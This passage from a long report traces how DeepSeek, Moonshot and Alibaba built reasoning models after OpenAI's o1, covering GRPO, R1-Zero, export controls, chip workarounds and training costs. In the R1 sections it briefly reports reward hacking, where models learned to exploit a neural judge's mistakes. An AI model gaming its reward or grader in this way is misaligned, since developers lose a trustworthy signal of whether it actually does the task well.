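OpenAI did not publish the learning algorithm, how it scored answers, the training problems or the model's size. It also showed users only a summary of the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

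The post left open whether good reasoning required some kind of search. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74 percent of AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. A reader could easily have concluded that good reasoning depended on the scoring function, especially since OpenAI researchers had published work in 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution.

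### From o1-preview to R1

DeepSeek was the first Chinese lab to respond, opening DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview to the public on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) reported scores at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, and showed that accuracy on AIME rose with the length of the model's chain of thought, which users could read in full. According to *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the same day, the model was stronger than o1-preview on mathematics, about equal on programming and weaker on other tests.

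Alibaba's Qwen team followed in late November with QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model. It too was strong mainly in mathematics. Both models matched an early version of o1, but OpenAI already had a much better version.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 closed most of the remaining gap in January. The table's scores for QwQ, R1 and the December version of o1 come from DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The o1-preview scores come from OpenAI, and the Kimi k1.5 scores come from Moonshot.

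| Test | o1-preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 85.5 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 54.5 | 75.7 | 71.5 | – |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | – | – | 96.6 | 96.3 | 94 |

R1 scored lower than o1 on some benchmarks. It scored 30.1 against o1's 47.0 on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, and 53.3 against 61.7 on Aider, which tests code editing. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using the model from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed somewhat.

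R1's mathematical result held up on questions published after its training. It solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems on an AIME 2025 paper, and o1 solved 12. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's pretrained model, solved 3.3. Kimi k1.5, unlike R1, could also reason about images. It scored 74.9 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and OpenAI had reported 73.9 for o1.

### Grading answers against each other

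DeepSeek had its learning algorithm seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024. GRPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and many labs used to train chatbots.

PPO needs a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model predicts the final reward from a partly written answer, and training then favours whatever does better than predicted. The second network uses a lot of memory and compute, and its predictions are poor for long reasoning because the model being trained may later reverse what it has written.

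GRPO drops the value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, software gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the group's average takes the place of the prediction:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

$A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Suppose that the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of

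$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = 1.73$$

and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success or a rare failure therefore has the largest effect. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

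The software then makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. It uses each batch of answers for several updates, so by the later updates the model has already changed a little since it wrote them. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies the advantage by a ratio for each token:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}$$

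The ratio's numerator is the probability that the current model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, and its denominator is the probability that the older version gave it. A clipping rule stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once the ratio is too far from 1. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion weights, raising its score on GSM8K from 82.9 to 88.2 and on MATH from 46.8 to 51.7. These gains were useful but gave little indication of the later progress in reasoning models. DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit was to reduce the resources that experiments needed.

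### Training on correct answers alone

DeepSeek's most informative experiment was R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and applied GRPO directly to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek used simple rules to set the reward. Software checked mathematical answers and ran the model's programs on test cases. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, so that software could separate it from the answer, but how the model reasoned did not affect the reward. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge because in large runs the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

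At each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

The answers also became much longer. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model hardly used "wait" to interrupt itself early in training, but used it often after about step 8,000. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. R1-Zero had learned the long, self-checking reasoning that OpenAI described in o1, although its reward took no account of length or self-checking.

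The R1-Zero run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and the reinforcement learning for R1 took about 80 more. Together they took less than 12 of the 130 days, and the rest were available for experiments and for finishing the underlying model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek started again from the same pretrained model and trained R1 in four stages:

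1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, adding a reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on all of them.
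4. It ran reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps, with rules for reasoning problems and neural judges for helpfulness and safety. It used the judges only in the last 400 steps, because more steps led to reward hacking.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
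| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The later stages mostly made the model pleasant to use. R1 was only two points better than R1-Zero on AIME, so the mathematical ability came almost entirely from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the part OpenAI's post had hinted at. The readable, first-person style of R1's reasoning came from the examples in stage 1, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns readers not to mistake it for human-like intelligence.

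Some of what made this work doesn't appear in the formulas. In stage 2, DeepSeek set GRPO's clipping limit to 10, which lets a token become 11 times as likely before clipping stops the update. Common settings are closer to 0.2. DeepSeek found that a lower limit kept the model from learning from many tokens, and that a higher one could make training unstable.

### What failed

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on small models, as any lab short of compute would. Its models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. A lab that had tested only small models could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work.

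DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of a solution, an approach OpenAI researchers had published. It found steps hard to define and even harder to check for correctness. Automatic labels were unreliable, human labels were too slow to collect, and using a neural model to score steps invited reward hacking. The method helped choose among finished answers, but its benefits in training didn't justify the extra computation.

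DeepSeek's third attempt borrowed Monte Carlo tree search from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The method explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. DeepSeek split answers into parts and searched over them, but text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to guide it, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough one.

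These failures are evidence that DeepSeek was searching for a method. It would have had little reason to use compute on the alternatives if it had OpenAI's recipe, and no need for them if it only wanted to imitate o1's answers. The account is DeepSeek's own, but other labs could check its claims, and Moonshot came to similar conclusions.

### Moonshot's algorithm

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 without a value model, step-by-step rewards or tree search. It used a variant of online mirror descent, a method that improves a model in rounds. In each round it seeks the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that began the round. The contribution of each answer to the update is

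$$(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\nabla$ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the quantity after it fastest, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like GRPO, this compares each answer with the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it uses a smooth penalty instead of clipping. In the example with one right answer out of four, the right answer counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Both rules give a success more weight on a hard problem than on an easy one. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO enlarge the updates from questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

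Moonshot's other main contribution was a practical way to train with long chains of thought. The company let them run to 128,000 tokens and found that performance kept improving with length. Generating such long answers slows training, because the whole batch must wait for the slowest one to finish. Moonshot's software therefore saved unfinished answers and continued them in a later round.

The two companies released their models on the same day, so neither could have worked from the other's finished report. They may still have shared a starting point, since GRPO had been public for almost a year and researchers in the same field talk to each other. But they decided separately to leave things out.

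### Alibaba's repair of GRPO

The Qwen team used GRPO, but *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO could make training collapse in long runs on large models. The team could not recover a collapsed run, even by returning to an earlier saved version and changing the settings.

They traced the fault to the ratio $w_{i,t}$. It corrects for an outdated model, which works when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each position in an answer. The ratios therefore add noise that builds up over thousands of tokens. The problem is worse in a mixture of experts. In a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, a single update changed about 10 percent of the experts that the router chose for the same answer, which made the probabilities of individual tokens jump.

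Alibaba had been managing this by recording which experts the old model used and forcing the new one to use them too, which cost memory and communication between chips. In July 2025 it published a replacement for the ratio itself. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens, so $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a four-token answer with ratios of 2, 0.5, 1.1 and 1, GRPO would weight the first token four times as heavily as the second, before any clipping. GSPO gives all four tokens a weight of 1.02, the fourth root of the ratios' product, 1.1. A single weight fits the reward better, because the software grades the answer as a whole.

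Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on the 30-billion-weight model, using the recorded experts to help GRPO. GSPO trained stably without them and scored higher for the same compute, even though its clipping rule discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. This suggests that much of what GRPO had been learning from was noise. Alibaba ran the comparison itself, on one model, but it also used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

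Other researchers took up Alibaba's GSPO. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes group-based methods such as GRPO as a strong baseline and credits GSPO with making training more stable. *PIGEONS* (2026) uses GSPO to train a model that describes long videos. Alibaba had taken GRPO, a competitor's method, found out why it failed at scale and fixed it, much as Moonshot had done with Muon.

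### How independent the work was

Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote publicly after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that led to o1. Unlike outsiders, Chen knew o1's unpublished method and could compare it with DeepSeek's. OpenAI also had no commercial reason to be generous to a competitor. But Chen said only "some of the core ideas", so DeepSeek may have missed others.

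David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a different charge, that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2025). This charge concerns the source of some training text, and it could be true even if DeepSeek worked out the method alone.

The people behind R1 had been working on the problem for some time. *DeepSeekMath* had eleven authors, at least eight of whom were core contributors to R1. Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, also introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. The team had already collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that such a group would recognise the value of a hint that meant little to others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly said that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI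 Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment on a model that can't have learned to reason from o1's outputs. It took Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model existed, and trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems and 18.1 percent of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Its scores are far below R1's, but the improvement qualifies DeepSeek's finding about small models by showing that one that specialises in mathematics can benefit from reinforcement learning.

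*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. During the review, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said the denial was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, could not be completely sure it was true, but thought other labs' replications suggested OpenAI's data was unnecessary.

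Peer reviewers can't establish what was in a company's training data, so the replications are stronger evidence. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion weights to solve number puzzles, for about $30 of compute. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University attempted a much closer replication. They ran GRPO on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and at first scored only 30 percent on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same model. After fixing several faults they reached 50 percent, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details.

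So the method works without OpenAI's data, and a capable team can reproduce it. But the ByteDance result also supports the friction argument, because even with a full paper, skilled engineers at first reached slightly less than two-thirds of the original score. By 2026 the method was standard enough that a Stanford course (2026) taught GRPO and R1-Zero.

### The value of knowing that it works

DeepSeek and Moonshot still learned from OpenAI that a reasoning model was possible, that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would produce one, and that the gains continued as compute grew. A research manager who knows this can put most of a team on one idea without fearing that it is a dead end.

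Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done so. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 from limited public information within seven months of its release.

DeepSeek's dates fit this explanation. It had GRPO in February 2024 and gained five points on MATH with it, but it released its first reasoning model nine months later, 69 days after o1-preview. However, DeepSeek's underlying models also improved greatly in 2024, and its experiments with small models suggest that the method would not have worked well much earlier. The dates alone can't separate the two causes.

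However, every AI company received the same hint on the same day. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a month after R1, and the French company Mistral released its first in June. Release dates depend on commercial plans as well as ability, so they are an imperfect measure of ability. They do show that the hint was not enough by itself, and that three Chinese labs were among the quickest to use it.

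Epoch AI doubts that copying of this kind can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower still has to find out what works and pay for a training run, while the leader keeps advancing. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

Stolen information could reduce the experimentation needed to rebuild a reasoning model. A company reveals that a product is possible by launching it, so a thief doesn't need to steal that knowledge. After OpenAI's launch, DeepSeek still had to learn by experiment that automatic checks of final answers are a good enough reward, that tree search and step-by-step rewards are not worth using, that tests on small general models give misleadingly bad results, and how loosely to set one clipping limit. Those findings would fit on a page. They would be of little use to an organisation that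 couldn't run the training, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could run it.

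## Training with fewer and weaker chips

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did this work under American limits on the chips they could buy. AI training runs on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications in parallel, and NVIDIA makes most of the best ones. Gilli and Gilli argue that imitators fail without the right machines, as the Soviet Union did with its submarine propellers. The chip limits are therefore a test of how far skilled engineers can make up for poor equipment.

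### Which chips the rules allowed

The first broad controls on chip exports to China date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US agency that issues them. They covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which does AI calculations as fast as its H100 but has slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau restricted fast chips regardless of link speed, which ended legal sales of the H800 to China. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed but plenty of fast memory. It suits running finished models better than training them.

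| Date | Change in US rules | Best NVIDIA chip on sale to Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with fast calculation and fast links | H800 (from 2023) |
| October 2023 | Limits on fast calculation alone | H20 (from 2024) |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None without a licence |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and weaker chips | H200, with a licence |

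The H200 is an H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling it to China. For example, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and a seller may ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers. Beijing also hesitated, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In early 2026 it gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other companies conditional approval to buy some H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

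Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese company's own foreign sites, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Data centres with other owners could still serve Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced curbs on this practice. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face further licensing requirements, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Renting and smuggling make it hard to know how much compute any Chinese lab has.

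### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. Links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted H100. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

Slow links especially hurt a mixture-of-experts model, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In DeepSeek's cluster, this communication took about as long as the calculation. If the chips had not done both at once, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

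DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. DualPipe pairs a forward pass on one small batch of text with a backward pass on another, so that a chip calculates for one batch while the other batch's data travels. It also feeds batches into the network from both ends, which shortens the time some chips sit idle. At best, this overlap halves the time for each step. But every chip must hold parts of two copies of the model and set aside up to 20 of its 132 processing units for moving data.

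DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Data moves about four times faster within a server than between servers. Each layer of V3 has 256 experts that the router can choose from, in eight groups of 32, with one group on each server. Each token uses eight experts, so in the worst case it would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The software sends one copy of the token to each of those servers and forwards it to the right chips over the faster internal links, so a token crosses the slow network at most four times instead of eight. DeepSeek removed the four-server limit in V4.

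### Eight-bit arithmetic

Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take up half the memory and in theory double the speed of calculation, but an eight-bit number can take only 256 values. In DeepSeek's format, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software therefore scales each set of numbers to fit before converting it, and a single very large value can cause small ones to round to zero. If a set contains one value of 1,000 and many of about 0.001, scaling 1,000 down to 448 turns 0.001 into 0.00045, which rounds to zero.

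According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's software scales the data passing between layers in groups of 128 numbers and the weights in blocks of 128 by 128, so an extreme value reduces accuracy only within its own group or block.

The engineers found a second fault in the chip itself. When an H800 adds up many eight-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2 percent. To limit this error, DeepSeek's software moves the running total to more accurate 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

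To test its eight-bit method, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens each, once with that method and once with 16-bit numbers. The training loss differed by less than 0.25 percent. NVIDIA's software had supported eight-bit training for some time, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that no open large model had used it before. As with Muon, DeepSeek's contribution was to find and fix the problems that appear at scale.

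The chairman of the US House of Representatives' committee on China said in January 2026 that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance with training V3. If he is right, some of the know-how came from the chips' designer. A thief would not usually have such help, although an ordinary NVIDIA customer might.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the following chip-hours and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

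| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This comes to about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The report states that the cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. Renting the same chips for a full year at the same rate would cost $36 million.

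SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the quoted cost of the run. The two figures measure different things, because a company can use its servers for many training runs and for serving customers, and High-Flyer uses some of the machines for trading. But the larger figure is a better guide to what it takes to become a lab like DeepSeek.

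*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a further objection from American security agencies, who claimed in September 2026 that training on American models' outputs let DeepSeek understate its costs. This objection concerns what the cost figure leaves out, but the chip-hours themselves are plausible for a model of V3's size, as a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows.

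Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for that model, 11 times DeepSeek's total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the arithmetic at about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Multiplying by the number of tokens and dividing by the time gives the average speed of each chip. For V3's pretraining it is

$$\frac{250\times10^{9}\times 14.8\times10^{12}}{2.664\times10^{6}\times 3600}\approx 3.9\times10^{14}$$

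operations per second. The same calculation for Llama, with its 15.6 trillion tokens, gives about $3.4\times10^{14}$. DeepSeek thus got slightly more work out of each hour on a weaker chip, although eight-bit arithmetic gave it an advantage that Meta didn't use.

Nearly all of the elevenfold saving came from the mixture of experts, which needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token. The scheduling and eight-bit arithmetic kept that saving from being lost on weaker chips. V3 looks especially efficient next to Llama because Meta chose a design that uses every weight for every token. American companies with unpublished designs may have trained more efficiently than Meta. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, but calls that figure speculative and thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

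### The cost of experiments

A lab that adopts an outside technique has to test it before risking a full training run. DeepSeek tries each new method thoroughly on small models, makes a few adjustments on large ones, and then combines all the methods in a single run. Even this careful procedure is expensive. The larger of its two eight-bit tests used a model of about 230 billion weights. At roughly 155 billion operations per token, training that model twice on a trillion tokens takes

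$$2\times 155\times10^{9}\times10^{12} = 3.1\times10^{23}$$

operations, or about 8 percent of the arithmetic in V3's pretraining. Twelve such tests would cost as much as the final run, and V3 contained several new methods. A lab can save by testing only on small models, but DeepSeek's failed attempts at reinforcement learning on small general models show how badly this can mislead.

Most of an AI company's compute goes into experiments, according to Epoch AI, and this is where a shortage hurts most. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. MiniMax and Z.ai are among the smaller Chinese developers, and Alibaba has its own cloud business, so the gap may be narrower for its Qwen models.

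### Huawei's chips

China's main alternative to NVIDIA's chips is Huawei's Ascend line. After R1's release, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips for its next model, R2. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that persistent technical problems during training delayed the model. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). According to press reports cited by SiliconANGLE (2025), Huawei had sent a team of engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. Critics quoted in the SiliconANGLE article blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software.

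Inference is easier than training because a few servers can answer a user's question on their own, and if one fails, another can take over. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results at every step for weeks, so a single fault can stop them all.

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they agree with each other. They are some of the best evidence for the friction argument in this field, because DeepSeek reportedly failed for lack of suitable machines even though it had the people, the methods and help from the supplier's engineers.

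By April 2026 the situation had improved, though it is unclear by how much. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek tested a new version of its overlapping method on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips. The new version made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and inference for tasks that need quick replies up to 1.96 times as fast. These results are for generating text, which reinforcement learning also requires, and not for pretraining.

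Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict:

- Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used NVIDIA's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters.
- Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself said it had used Ascend chips to train the new model.
- An unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on NVIDIA's most advanced chips, in spite of the controls. Reuters could not learn how the official knew this.

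These claims are compatible, since a company can use different chips for different stages. It is well established that V4 runs on Huawei's chips. Huawei is the only source for the claim that its chips did some of V4-Flash's training, which took only about a quarter of the computation of the larger V4-Pro's. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on Huawei's chips.

A group that includes Huawei later trained the finished V4-Pro further, adjusting all its weights on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is progress, but the group started from a model that DeepSeek had already pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Chinese developers also can't get enough domestic chips, partly because US rules restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant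 quoted by Liu.

### How much compute an invention needs

If experiments take so much compute, a shortage of chips ought to slow the invention of new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this with a catalogue of 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. The catalogue excludes methods that were widely cited but that neither developer used.

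For each method, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total arithmetic spent training every model in the paper, ablations included, and the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, the 2017 Google design that all these language models are based on, took $4\times10^{19}$ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no arithmetic, because they perform the same calculation faster and can be checked without training a model. Some of these nine still needed many chips, since a method for dividing work among chips can only be tested on a large cluster.

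Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting it to eight H100 chips. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 256 times as many chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries.

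This conclusion may not last. Among methods that needed more than a negligible amount of arithmetic, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold each year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, the median method will need $10^{24}$ operations, more than a quarter of the number used to pretrain V3.

Barnett lists several limits to the study. Papers describe successes, so the totals omit failed and preliminary experiments. The catalogue omits closed models, which use some of the largest clusters, and it omits reinforcement learning and other later training. It may overstate China's share of the inventions because developers tend to cite themselves, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 methods Barnett traced in its model. Researchers under a real cap would probably have used their compute more carefully, so the study may exaggerate how many methods a cap would rule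 out.

Barnett counts only the compute behind the paper that introduced a method, which is the analysis's most important limit for judging absorption. Showing later that the method holds up in large models often takes much more. DeepSeek's larger eight-bit test took about 500 times the arithmetic that Barnett attributes to FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention faster. A lab with few chips can therefore invent a method, or understand someone else's, with much less compute than it needs to find out whether the method is safe to use in a large model.

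### Whether scarcity makes labs efficient

Many observers think the controls pushed Chinese labs into finding better methods. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that having less compute led Chinese labs to find more efficient forms of attention, while American labs at first used more compute on an inefficient technique.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some statistical support. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compression, cheaper fine-tuning, faster inference and running models on small devices. The paper presents this as an association. ChatGPT, released the month after the controls, gave every developer a new reason to care about running costs. The topics also mostly concern adapting and using finished models rather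 than training new ones.

DeepSeek's engineering is more direct evidence. It sent each token to at most four servers because its network was slow, and it avoided a common way of dividing up calculations because the H800's links were too slow for it. These solutions worked around the limits of DeepSeek's own cluster and would be much less useful on unrestricted chips. Eight-bit training and latent attention are useful to anyone, but engineers with plenty of chips also want such savings. Latent attention shrinks the key-value cache, and Google researchers published the earlier methods of doing that.

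Efficiency gains that every lab can use don't close a gap in compute, wherever they came from. Suppose one lab has 1 unit of compute and its rival has 10. If the first lab doubles its efficiency, it has 2 units of effective compute, but the rival has 20 once it copies the method. Epoch AI makes this argument and adds that labs with more compute may gain more, because some innovations, such as the transformer, save proportionally more in larger training runs. Chinese labs make copying easy by publishing their methods. They still keep an advantage until rivals have trained new models with the same methods. They can also reach any fixed level of ability with fewer chips than before, which matters if the concern is what a model can do rather than who leads.

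Epoch AI suggests that scarcity might help for longer because a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, so it may try ideas that a richer lab would avoid. However, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said in January 2026 that China has plenty of talent but too few people willing to take risks. Speaking at a meeting of AI developers in Beijing, he also said that China had repeatedly shown it could quickly catch up with or replicate Western advances.

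Two people who build China's leading models were gloomier at the same meeting. Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 percent, and called even 20 percent very optimistic. Lin said American companies were putting massive compute into next-generation research while Chinese developers were "relatively stretched thin". Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. Both had an interest in easier access to chips, which gave them a reason to sound pessimistic. But Tang also had a strong reason to sound confident, because Z.ai sold shares to the public that same month.

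## How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

A lab short of chips can save compute by training on the answers of another company's model. American companies and officials accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of doing this with American models on a large scale. If they are right and the effect is large, these labs' benchmark scores partly reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's work.

### How a model learns from another model's answers

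In 2015 Google researchers described what became the standard form of distillation. A small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p_T(v)$ and the student gives it $p_S(v)$, the penalty at each position is

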